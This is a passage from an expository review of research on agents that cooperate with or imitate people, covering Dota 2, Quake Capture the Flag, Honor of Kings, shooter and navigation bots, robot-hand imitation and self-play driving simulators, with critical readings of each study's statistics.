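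The developer chose which comments to publish, and published them without win rates for mixed teams, ratings or a comparison with human teammates. According to WIN.gg, 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode during the four public days, which shows interest in the mode but not how well it worked.

OpenAI Five's ability to play with people is surprising, given how badly self-play agents do with them in Overcooked. The game may partly explain this. Dota 2's map is large, and a hero can help its team in many ways without matching a teammate's exact movements, whereas two Overcooked cooks in a narrow loop block each other. The developers also varied the heroes and their items during training, so each copy of the agent had to cope with teammates that behaved differently from game to game.

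OpenAI Five's style may have helped too. Berner and colleagues report that its play became more human-like as it improved. It began to concentrate gold on its strongest heroes, as people do, and to avoid fights when it was behind. But it moved heroes around the map more often than people, took more risks with badly wounded heroes and readily used powerful abilities that people would save. Irpan (2019) wrote in a blog post the day after the match that the bot "does play weird, even if it does win anyways".

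### Capture the Flag with unknown teammates

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams, usually of two players each, try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map layout changes from game to game.

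The Capture the Flag agents receive the same kind of screen image as a human player, at a lower resolution, and don't learn from human games. Thirty of them train together, and each game draws teammates and opponents of similar skill from this group. Each agent has its own internal reward values for events such as picking up a flag. From time to time, weaker agents copy stronger ones and randomly change some of these values. The population-play agent in Overcooked also learned alongside its partners, and it scored lower with people than Fictitious Co-Play did.

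Forty people with experience of first-person games each played seven tournament games on teams drawn at random from people and agents. They did not know which players were agents and were not allowed to communicate.

Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. No pair of people beat a pair of the best agents, but mixed pairs of one person and one agent did 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that their agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, including people. DeepMind (2019) reports that survey participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

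Participants didn't know which players were agents, so prejudice for or against machines is unlikely to explain that rating. But they were comparing the agents with human strangers who played much worse and couldn't talk with them. Participants may well have called a teammate collaborative because it kept capturing flags, whether or not it was trying to cooperate.

### Did the mixed teams win through skill or coordination?

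The 5% result is what one would expect if coordination played no part. Jaderberg and colleagues rate players on the assumption that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If one team's total is d points higher than the other's, the weaker team wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Suppose an agent's rating is g points higher than a person's. A mixed team then trails a pair of agents by g points, and a pair of people trails by 2g. If the mixed team has a 5% chance of beating the agents, its odds are 1 to 19. Doubling the gap squares the odds, so a pair of people would have odds of 1 to 361, or a chance of about 0.3%. In a small tournament, mixed teams would probably beat the agents occasionally and human pairs would probably never beat them, even if every player ignored their teammate.

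The agents had an advantage in individual skill. Their attempts to tag an opponent succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. They took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag after an opponent came into view, and people took 559. Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by making the agents less accurate without retraining them. At human levels of accuracy, agents still won more often against the game's built-in bots than people did. Delaying their successful tags to 375 milliseconds made no difference, but delaying them to 448 milliseconds reduced their win rate to 85%.

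Good aim therefore doesn't fully explain the agents' strength. The rest could still be individual skill, such as navigating an unfamiliar maze. All of these tests also used teams made up only of agents.

Some evidence suggests that the agents took account of their teammates. One unit in the network was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate who had the flag, but they mostly stopped later. Their overall behavior was most like people's after about 200,000 training games, less than half of the total, and became less so as the agents grew stronger.

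Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, practiced against the same pair of agents. After six hours on a single map, they won consistently by working out the agents' usual routes and guiding each other around them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. Their coordination on the single map suggests that the ban on talking held back the human pairs in the tournament.

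Researchers would need a different experiment to separate skill from coordination. They could rate people and agents individually, then check whether mixed teams win more often than the sum of the ratings predicts. More directly, they could give people two kinds of teammate with equal individual skill, only one of which can coordinate with them. If teams win more often with the teammate that can coordinate, the difference must come from coordination.

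### Agents that exchange commands with people

*Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment in Honor of Kings, Tencent's five-a-side mobile game. Like Dota 2, the game is a multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA. Players can drag a signal onto a small map to suggest, for example, that the team attack a dragon.

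Gao and colleagues built a three-part agent, starting from Wukong, an earlier Tencent agent that had learned by playing on teams made up only of agents and could easily beat strong players. They turned each suggestion into a command with a place to go, something to do there and a 20-second time limit.

The first part proposes commands, and it is the only part that learned directly from human games. Gao and colleagues took replays by players in the top 1%, without stating how many, and trained a network to predict where a player would be 20 seconds later and what they would be doing. This is behavioral cloning of plans instead of individual actions. The second part carries out a command. It is a version of Wukong trained further by self-play, with an extra reward for getting closer to the chosen place. The third part, also trained by self-play, compares the agent's own command with those from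 its teammates and selects the one likely to bring the most reward, so the agent can refuse a bad suggestion.

Gao and colleagues compared this agent with two others that could carry out commands equally well. The silent agent followed only its own commands and sent none. The random agent followed a command picked at random. All the agents reacted more slowly than usual, to match strong human players, and they could exchange commands with people but not with one another.

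Fifteen players from the top 1% and fifteen from the top 30% took part. Each played 20 matches as the only person on a team with four agents, without knowing which kind of agents they were. The top 1% players also played on teams that included two or three people. The opponents were always five silent agents.

| Agent teammates | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
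|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Communicating | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Five silent agents would win half their matches against five identical opponents. Replacing one agent with a human player from the top 1% lowered the team's win rate to 42%, and replacing it with one from the top 30% lowered it to 23%. So a mixed team can have a respectable win rate even though the person makes it weaker than a team of agents. When the agents could communicate, a team with one top human player won 54% of its matches.

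The silent and communicating agents were about equally skilled, so comparing them separates coordination from skill far better than the Capture the Flag tournament does. If the matches were divided evenly, each figure in the first two columns is based on about 100 matches, and the gain from communication is roughly twice its standard error. The communicating agents also ranked first in all four columns.

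It is less clear who adapted to whom. The communicating agents followed 73% of the top players' commands and 61% of the weaker players'. People followed the agents' commands more often, at 79% for top players and 73% for the others. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people taking good advice from stronger teammates.

Participants rated their teammates from 1 to 5 after each match. The communicating agents averaged 4.3 with the weaker players and 4.5 with the stronger ones, and the silent agents averaged 2.7 and 2.5. The random agents averaged 1.3 and 1.2, although participants thought these agents responded to commands somewhat better than the silent ones did. Participants evidently didn't want a teammate that obeyed without judgment, but the ratings followed the same order as the win rates, so participants may simply have liked the agents they won with.

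People probably found the commands sensible because the agent had learned them from human games, but Gao and colleagues didn't test an agent whose commands came from self-play alone, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Rewarding the agent for the person's gains

In a later experiment, people won less often with the agents they preferred. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, first asked 30 participants what they wanted from a match. The most popular goal, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, the game's measure of individual performance. Participants also wanted to take part in team fights, have highlights such as defeating several opponents in quick succession, and collect resources.

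People achieve many of these goals unaided, so an agent that is rewarded for winning and given a bonus whenever the person achieves a goal may receive the bonus without having helped. An agent trained this way followed its human teammate around for the entire match, and its win rate fell so far that Gao and colleagues did not test it with people.

Their solution is to reward only the improvement. They first had ordinary Wukong agents play with a human model and trained a network to estimate V₀(s), the reward that the person can expect to collect from situation s onward with such teammates. When the new agent takes action a, the person's gain is

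Δ(s, a) = (the reward the person then collects) − V₀(s)

A second network estimates Δ⁺(s), the average gain from actions that help in that situation. The agent then becomes more likely to repeat an action if this total is positive:

A(s, a) + 2 · [Δ(s, a) − Δ⁺(s)]

A(s, a) measures how much better than expected the action was for the agent's original objective of winning. For example, suppose a person would normally collect 3 points in some situation but collects 5 after the agent leaves a monster for them, a gain of 2. If helpful actions there usually gain 1.5, the agent receives an extra 2 × 0.5 = 1. The agent would still avoid the action if leaving the monster hurt the team's chances by more than that.

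Half of the training games had no human model, so that the agent would not forget how to win. The human model was JueWu-SL, a Tencent agent trained to imitate players, and it stayed fixed throughout. The design is therefore related to a best response to a human model, except that the agent is also trained to increase the human model's rewards.

Thirty people, again half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, played 20 matches each. Their teammates were either four Wukong agents or four gain-trained agents, and they did not know which. The opposing team was four Wukong agents and the human model.

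| Measure | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with gain-trained agents | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with gain-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Person's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Person's highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Person's participation in fights | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Gaming experience, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
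| Overall preference, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

When the agents helped with personal goals, the win rate fell by about five percentage points for the top players and four for the others. Each figure is based on around 150 matches, and the drops are smaller than their standard errors, but the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated matches. To limit the drop, Gao and colleagues suggest having the agent help with personal goals only while it estimates that the team is doing well enough.

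The gain in satisfaction was much larger. One participant said that Wukong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued". A rating of 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates, and participants rated the gain-trained agents above 3 and Wukong at or below it. They preferred the gain-trained agents even though those agents won less often and each win earned participants an extra $2. However, participants had read in the instructions that their teammates would help with their individual goals, which may have led them to judge the agents by that standard. No participant played with human teammates during the study, so they had to compare the agents with people from memory.

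These results show that people can care more about having a worthwhile part in the game than about strength or coordination. They don't show that an agent needs human data to give people such a part, because the gain-trained agent differs from Wukong in both its objective and its training with a human model. Gao and colleagues did not test the new objective with a self-play agent in the person's place.

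Gao and colleagues' four agents also had only one human teammate to satisfy. When a team includes several people, as in an ordinary match, one player's highlight may come at another's expense, and the agents can't give everyone the best monsters. Gao and colleagues write that their AI is already in use in games and suggest using it to teach beginners, but they report no data from players outside the experiment.

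## Shooters and 3D games: can observers tell the agent from a person?

In chess, researchers can check whether a model chose the same move as a person. A player in a 3D game steers, turns the camera and aims many times a second, and no two people cross the same room in exactly the same way. Researchers therefore often ask observers to judge how human an agent looks, usually from short clips shown singly or in pairs.

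When judges see one clip of a person and one of an agent, the agent does well if they pick out the person only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Tests with single clips have no such baseline, because judges also mistake people for programs. How often judges call an agent human therefore means little unless they have also judged clips of people.

Looking human to a spectator is also different from being a good partner, as the Capture the Flag agents showed.

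### Running across a map

Navigation is the simplest skill that researchers have tested this way. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) had people and agents run to one of 16 places on a large map in a commercial 3D game. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, without human data. They gained reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and lost reward for falling off the map or taking too long. The "symbolic" agent received only numbers, such as the distance and direction of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing the distance to its surroundings.

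Sixty judges each compared six pairs of clips that showed a person and an agent, and four pairs that showed the two agents. The half who saw the person paired with the hybrid agent picked the person 84% of the time, and the half who saw the person paired with the symbolic agent did so 77% of the time. Both agents reached the goal reliably, so the judges must have told them from the person by the way they moved.

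By these figures, the symbolic agent looked slightly more human. But when judges compared the two agents directly, they usually picked the hybrid one. How often they did so depended on what else they had seen. Judges who had been comparing people with the hybrid agent picked it 78% of the time, while the other judges picked it 62% of the time, even though the researchers had matched the clips. If judgments depend on the other clips in the test, scores from different studies are hard to compare.

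Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, showed that an agent can pass this kind of test without any recordings of people. They saw that the two earlier agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly, so they trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a penalty for each of these faults. Each collision with a wall subtracted 0.05 from the agent's reward, for example, so twenty collisions would cancel the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They also let the agent choose from six turning angles on each side instead of three, so that it could turn more smoothly. The human knowledge in this agent comes from its designers' choice of penalties.

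| Agent | Human-style constraints | How often judges picked the person (Devlin and colleagues, average) | How often judges picked the person (Milani and colleagues, median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | None | 77% | 83% |
| Hybrid | None | 84% | 83% |
| Hybrid with penalties and finer turns | Handwritten | Not tested | 50% |

Milani and colleagues recruited 50 online judges for each of the older agents and 92 for the new one. An agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. Having fewer judges widens the interval and makes passing easier, but the new agent had the most judges and still passed. A more serious weakness is that everyone who judged a given agent saw the same six pairs of clips, so the study tested few examples of each agent's behavior. The task, running to a known goal, also gives an agent few chances to do anything odd.

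Milani and colleagues analyzed 395 of the judges' explanations for their choices. Judges looked at how smoothly the character moved, whether it seemed to have a goal, whether it avoided obstacles and whether it responded sensibly to its surroundings. Some relied only on a feeling, and others compared the character's movements with how they would play. One wrote that the more human-like character "runs in straight lines and goes to where he needs to be going". The penalties had directly targeted two of these cues, jerky movement and collisions.

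Devlin and colleagues also tried to replace the human judges with automatic classifiers. The best ones, which received only the character's position, distinguished people from agents 85% of the time. But all of the classifiers did poorly at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like, which a developer needs to know when trying to improve an agent. The researchers advise against rewarding agents for fooling such a classifier, because an agent may learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses instead of moving more like a person.

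### Shooter bots that learn from recorded games

In a shooter, players also have to aim, take cover and work with teammates, so a bot has more ways to look wrong, too many for a designer to list. Developers can instead train a bot on recordings of people playing. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a bot called MLMove on 123 hours of professional play. It controls the movement of both teams in Retakes, a mode of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in which one team defends a planted bomb and the other tries to retake the site. MLMove takes an average of half a millisecond per step on a single processor core. Speed matters because commercial games use most of their computing power for graphics.

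Durst and colleagues measured how much time players spent in each part of the map over 1,430 rounds. Statistics like this can show whether bots go where professionals go, but not whether a bot would seem human to someone watching it turn a corner.

In *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) evaluated their bots with both statistics and judges. They built a two-against-two game modeled on the commercial shooter Valorant, in which attackers try to plant a bomb and defenders try to stop them. They recorded 48.6 hours of play from 28 people, about 2.8 million steps, and trained the bots on it by behavioral cloning.

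Each bot receives the distance to whatever lies in each of 225 directions, instead of the screen image. The directions are close together near the center of its view and far apart at the edges, somewhat like human eyesight. A bot can notice an enemy at the edge of its view but may need several adjustments to aim at it, as a person would. It also receives the distance and direction of sounds such as footsteps, and its network has a memory of earlier time steps.

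Justesen and colleagues trained networks of six sizes and compared their play with the recordings. The smallest got stuck in various places on the map. A medium-sized one, with about 15 million parameters, was the most human-like overall. It came close to people in kills per round and round length, but it was among the worst at matching their speed. Most of the bots moved faster on average than people.

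Twenty experienced gamers then judged 32 clips of 15 seconds each, half showing people and half showing the medium-sized bot.

| Judgment | Clips of people | Clips of the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 30% |
| Don't know | 15% | 16% |
| Bot | 25% | 54% |

Judges could tell the bot from people, though not reliably. They called people human twice as often as they called the bot human. Justesen and colleagues call these results promising because judges took the bot for a person in nearly a third of cases. But judges also took people for bots in a quarter of cases, so some of their mistakes about the bot were probably guesses.

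The researchers selected and edited the clips by hand, which may have made the bot look better or worse than it usually does. A 15-second clip is too short to reveal some habits, such as moving too fast over a whole round. The judges didn't see any conventional bots or bots trained by reinforcement learning, so this test can't show how much the human recordings helped.

### Building movements from short human sequences

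*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* compares imitation with reinforcement learning, but on four simulated robot-hand tasks rather than games: opening a door, hammering in a nail, turning a pen to a given angle, and picking up a ball and moving it. For each task, the researchers had 25 recordings of a person controlling the hand remotely and used 22 for training.

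Their method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), combines imitation with reinforcement learning in two stages. They first cut the recordings into overlapping sequences of, typically, nine actions. One network, the encoder, compresses each sequence m and the situation in which it began into a list of numbers, e. The program replaces e with the most similar entry, eₖ, in a "codebook" of 16 entries. A second network, the decoder, receives eₖ and the situation and produces a sequence m̃, which should resemble the original. Training makes this sum small:

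‖m − m̃‖² + (terms that pull e and eₖ together)

The 16 entries come to represent the kinds of short movement people make, and the decoder adapts each one to the hand's current position.

In the second stage, an agent learns by reinforcement learning which entry to choose. The decoder turns each choice into nine actions, and the hand carries them all out before the agent chooses again. In a 200-step attempt, the agent makes about 22 choices, each from 16 options, instead of setting every joint of the hand 200 times. MAQ makes most unusual actions unavailable, whereas human-regularized training penalizes them.

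This restriction makes the motion look human because the fingers move together, at a human pace, within each sequence. An agent that chooses a new action at every step can twitch or reverse direction whenever that earns slightly more reward. Longer sequences also helped the agent complete its tasks. The best-rated version of MAQ succeeded in 25% of attempts with one action per sequence and 52% with nine.

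Nineteen judges took two tests. In the first, they saw a person and an agent side by side and tried to pick the person. In the second, they picked the more human-like of two clips, either of which might show an agent. The table leaves out two other versions of MAQ and one other reinforcement-learning agent.

| Player | Use of human recordings | Attempts that succeeded | Judges picked it over a person | Judges picked it over all others |
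|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | | 100% | | 74% |
| MAQ hybrid | Limits the available movements | 52% | 39% | 71% |
| Behavioral clone | Imitated directly | 11% | 24% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning with recordings | Mixed with its own experience | 68% | 24% | 38% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | None | 19% | 19% | 14% |

The hybrid scores almost as high as people in the last column, which averages over every opponent, including the weak agents. But when judges compared the hybrid directly with a person, they picked the person 61% of the time. Each figure in the direct test is based on 76 choices. If those choices are treated as independent, the hybrid's lead of 15 points over the behavioral clone is about twice its standard error.

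The agent that mixed recordings with its own experience looked no more human than the clone, although it succeeded far more often. Its training didn't prevent it from finding its own way to do the tasks. It opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one judge complained that it "opened the door rudely". In the hammering task it succeeded every time, but drove the nail in with a single, too forceful blow. The hybrid struck several times and re-aimed in between, as judges expected a person to.

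### Why the pure imitator looked less human

The clone had the same recordings as the hybrid but completed only 11% of its attempts. Judges who see a hand miss the ball or fail to lift the hammer can tell that a person isn't controlling it without studying its finger movements. With 22 recordings per task, the clone would soon have reached positions that no recording covers. The hybrid's reinforcement learning gives it practice at recovering from such positions, while its codebook keeps the recovery looking human. Justesen and colleagues' shooter bot had 2.8 million recorded steps to imitate, whereas the hammering recordings used for training contain only about 10,000.

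A failed attempt can still look human. People took an average of 451 steps to hammer in the nail, but the simulation stopped agents after 200. One version of MAQ never finished in time, yet four judges ranked it the most human-like player in that task. When the researchers raised the limit to 450 steps, the hammering success rate of the version in the table rose from 56% to 72%.

### A second codebook and a tougher field

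*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) added a second, finer codebook to MAQ. In the most successful form, the agent chooses one of 64 fine entries, and the program replaces it with the nearest of 16 broader ones before the decoder produces the movement. MAQ also had 16 entries, but the fine entries help training place the broader ones to cover the recorded movements more closely. The best-rated version completed 61% of its attempts, compared with 52% for the corresponding MAQ agent.

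Twenty-two judges compared people, three versions of the new method and three of MAQ. They picked people 71% of the time, the best new agent 54% and the best MAQ agent 48%. That MAQ agent had scored 71% in the earlier ranking, but that ranking included the clone and the ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, which it had usually beaten. Leaving them out would lower its score even if it was just as convincing. In direct comparisons with people, its result hardly changed, from 39% to 37%, while the best new agent reached 43%. Direct comparison with people is therefore the better measure for tracking progress across studies.

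Both figures are based on clips of the agents near their best. Luqman and colleagues recorded 25 attempts by each agent on each task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and drew the clips from the top five. They treated every agent the same way, so the selection doesn't obviously favor their own, but someone using the agents would also see attempts like the other twenty.

One judge rejected a clip of a real person because the hand overshot the target and had to be corrected twice. Luqman and colleagues attribute these movements to the person's remote control. An agent that copied such a recording faithfully might look less human than one that moved more smoothly.

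### A language model choosing among learned skills

People may notice more when they play against an agent than when they watch a clip. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played a two-against-two shooter in which a team wins by occupying a marked zone for eight seconds. Each person faced three kinds of opponent, none trained on recorded human games.

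The first was a behavior tree, a set of handwritten rules of the kind game developers have long used. The second was a single network trained by self-play and then against a simple scripted team. The third combined four separately trained skills: going to the zone, fighting, defending the zone and retreating to recover health. Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model trained on text, chose a skill for each of its two players about twice a second. Each time, it received a written summary of the game, and it had instructions on when each skill was useful.

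| Opponent | Participants who found it the most human-like | Games won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with learned skills | 9 of 15 | 25.6% |
| Single trained network | 5 of 15 | 1.1% |
| Behavior tree | 1 of 15 | 13.3% |

Hösch and colleagues report that these votes differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.027), though a standard chi-square test on the counts gives about 0.04. Most of the difference comes from the behavior tree, which received only one vote. The language model's lead over the trained network, nine votes to five, could easily have arisen by chance, so the study is better evidence that handwritten rules look artificial than that the language model looks more human. The language model's team was also the strongest opponent, and some participants may have taken skill as a sign of a human player. One wrote that it was "too bad to be human".

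The participants' comments show that whether a behavior seemed human depended on context. Several participants noticed that the behavior tree's players went to recover health when they were badly hurt, and one thought this looked programmed because they all did it "at the same health percentage". When the language model's players did much the same thing, another participant thought it made them seem more human. Some participants thought the language model's players were jumping to dodge bullets as people do, while others found the jumping too erratic.

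The language model's team received the highest average ratings for both enjoyment and human-likeness, but its human-likeness rating averaged 2.8 out of 5, below the neutral score of 3. Hösch and colleagues suggest that participants gave low ratings because they knew they were playing against AI. No one played against a human team, so it is unknown what rating real people would have received.

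## Simulated driving: how much human data is enough

Driving is a practical use for the methods from these games. A self-driving car has to share the road with people who already have conventions about which side to keep to, who goes first at a junction and how much space to leave. A car that learns different conventions may cause a crash, while the same failure in a game only lowers the score.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes came in variants of zero-sum games. Driving is not zero-sum, because drivers have separate goals but all want to avoid a collision. Self-play therefore lacks the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games.

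### How imitation and self-play go wrong on the road

Like other clones, a cloned driver drifts into situations that no recording covers. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a clone that predicted 97% to 99% of recorded driving actions correctly. It chose an action ten times a second, so if 2% of its choices were wrong, it would make at least one error in 80% of eight-second drives (1 − 0.98⁸⁰). In new scenes among recorded traffic, it reached its destination in only 44% of drives, hit another vehicle in 14% and left the road in 19%.

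Drift doesn't explain all of these failures. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second traffic recordings made with sensors on Waymo's vehicles. The clone learned only from the recording vehicle, whose movements are the most accurate part of the data. When it drove that vehicle in its training scenes, it reached the destination 70% of the time.

Self-play gives cars plenty of practice at getting out of trouble, since they start by driving at random and crash often. But it doesn't teach them how people drive. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that the cars settle on a side of the road by chance and may also drive uncomfortably close together, because each car's neighbors are copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn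 to drive in reverse or even sideways.

Standard reinforcement learning also encourages haste, because later rewards count for less. In the 2026 study, a reward loses 1% of its value every tenth of a second. Cars trained by pure self-play arrived after 3.8 seconds on average, when the reward is worth 68% of its full value. Cars given human-regularized training took 6.4 seconds on average, when it is worth 53%. Human drivers want to arrive on time but rarely care about saving a few seconds.

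### 1.6 billion kilometers without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for using no human driving data. In its simulator, Gigaflow, agents drove 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. One network controlled all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world.

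The Apple researchers obtained natural driving by describing it in a reward with nine terms, including penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light, and rewards for following the lane. The weights of most terms varied from car to car. Each car received only its own weights, so it had to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who drove against the traffic without knowing which was which. Some cars occasionally failed to detect others or braked for no reason. The researchers also kept red lights to ten seconds or less, because a longer wait might have made running the light worthwhile. Like a partner population, this training exposes an agent to many styles, but a single network produces them all.

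The same agent beat earlier specialized programs on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier program, and 92 on a set of long routes in the simulator CARLA, compared with 83. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recorded scenes, it collided in 0.43% of drives, compared with 4.59% for a behavioral clone. The clone was more human-like by one measure, staying an average of 2.3 meters from the human driver's position, compared with 5.9 meters for the agent.

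The nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks contain less human behavior than Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of the agent as driving among human traffic participants suggests. In both, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model sets the other cars' speeds, mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead, though in Waymax those cars follow the paths that people took.

In a separate test in which every car was driven by a copy of the agent set to drive cautiously, the agent averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, but the comparison favors the agent because it met only copies of itself.

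The researchers measured human-likeness with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which a program simulates many continuations of a recorded scene. The score reflects how probable those simulations make the real drivers' speeds, distances and other behavior. The Gigaflow agent scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving, 0.66 for the best imitation model in the comparison, and 0.50 for cars that never moved. The agent did well at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it matched human speeds less closely than every model trained on recordings.

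### Who gives way at a junction in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result in a real car. Their two networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. The better-studied one scored between 17 and 29 on three CARLA tests, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The Tartu cars show which habits can develop when the reward leaves something out, but not how well self-play can do at its best.

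Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, where the side-road car should give way. The reward didn't depend on yielding. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the line that marks where to yield, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The agents driving the cars had evidently learned some other way of deciding who goes first. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not brake for it.

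The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars also avoided the penalty for running red lights by using the oncoming lane. The cars stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. They yielded to 85% of those already walking across, but usually by driving behind them instead of stopping.

Developers could add reward terms for these faults, as Gigaflow's developers did for others. Sisask and colleagues would like to do this, but they have not found a general rule for telling whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning such behavior from human data.

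### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used human data for this purpose in 2024. Their reward is 1 for coming within two meters of the destination in time and 0 otherwise. A car that crashes or leaves the road disappears from the scene, so it can no longer earn the reward. They built a clone from 30 minutes of driving in 200 scenes, then trained cars by self-play with the kind of objective used for the Hanabi proxies, which balances the reinforcement learning loss against divergence from the clone. That divergence is

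Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a))

where τ(a) is the probability the clone gives to action a and π(a) is the agent's probability. It grows when the agent rules out something people do. The researchers gave it a weight of 0.06. As with the piKL rule in Diplomacy, even a light penalty can settle the choice between equally good conventions.

They tested the cars in 10,000 new scenes. In some tests, copies of the agent drove every car. In others, the agent drove one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements. The last column gives the average distance, in the 200 training scenes, between each car and the human driver's position at the same moment.

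| Agent | Reached goal, with copies | Reached goal, with recorded drivers | Collided, with copies | Collided, with recorded drivers | Gap from human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49.2% | 44.0% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 0.31 |
| Pure self-play | 85.7% | 67.4% | 8.9% | 27.3% | 1.32 |
| Human-regularized self-play | 86.7% | 76.3% | 6.4% | 14.7% | 0.54 |

Cars trained by pure self-play collided three times as often when they drove with recorded human drivers instead of copies of themselves. The human-regularized cars' performance dropped much less. With recorded drivers, they collided about as often as the behavior-cloned cars and reached their destinations far more often. The study's headline figures, a 93% goal rate and a 3% collision rate, come from a much easier test, in which cars drove with their own copies in the training scenes.

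Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched the cars in 50 scenes to see where the improvement came from. The human-regularized cars kept more distance from others, and their driving style fitted the recorded drivers' better. Both help in traffic, but a reward for leaving space might also teach cars to keep their distance.

### A stronger model of human driving

A clone built from half an hour of driving is a weak guide, so Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a much better one. Their reference model is a version of SMART, an imitation model that picks each car's next short movement from a vocabulary of 200, much as a language model picks words. It sees the whole scene, although the car in training sees only its surroundings. At every step, the car receives

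task reward + α · log ρ(a)

where ρ(a) is the reference model's probability for the action the car took. Training also subtracts β times the divergence Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

SPACeR measures this divergence in the opposite direction from Cornelisse and Vinitsky, so it penalizes agents most for actions that people avoid. If an agent swerves 10% of the time in a situation where people swerve 0.1% of the time, the penalty before weighting is 0.37 in SPACeR's direction and 0.10 in theirs.

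| Agent | Realism score | Gap from recorded path, closest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play with a clone penalty, as in 2024 | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| SMART with further training in simulation | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

The scores come from the same Waymo challenge that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used. SPACeR was clearly more human-like than pure self-play, and it collided less often than both imitation models, whose collision rates were 17% and 6%. Its network is about 50 times smaller than SMART's and simulates traffic about ten times as fast.

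The divergence penalty accounts for almost all of the gain. When Chang and colleagues used only the log-probability reward alongside the ordinary task reward, realism did not improve. Drivers in the same situation do different things, and a car rewarded most for the most likely action learns to take only that action. The reference model can be mediocre, since cars trained with a small version that scored 0.64 for realism still scored 0.73.

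Chang and colleagues found that realism scores can be misleading. In one scene the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, and a SPACeR car lost points for continuing safely along the road. If sensor errors make a recording show a collision that never happened, cars that repeat the collision score higher.

### From 52 days of driving down to 30 minutes

SPACeR doesn't reduce the need for human data, because its reference model learned from Waymo's entire training set. In 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues went back to a simple clone and measured how much data it needs. Their objective adds 0.075 times the 2024 divergence to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The main change is the amount of self-play, which rose from 140 million steps to 20 billion, or about 63 years of driving. Training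 takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The table shows results in 10,000 new scenes with recorded drivers. A drive is completed if the agent's car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road. An at-fault collision is one the agent's car caused.

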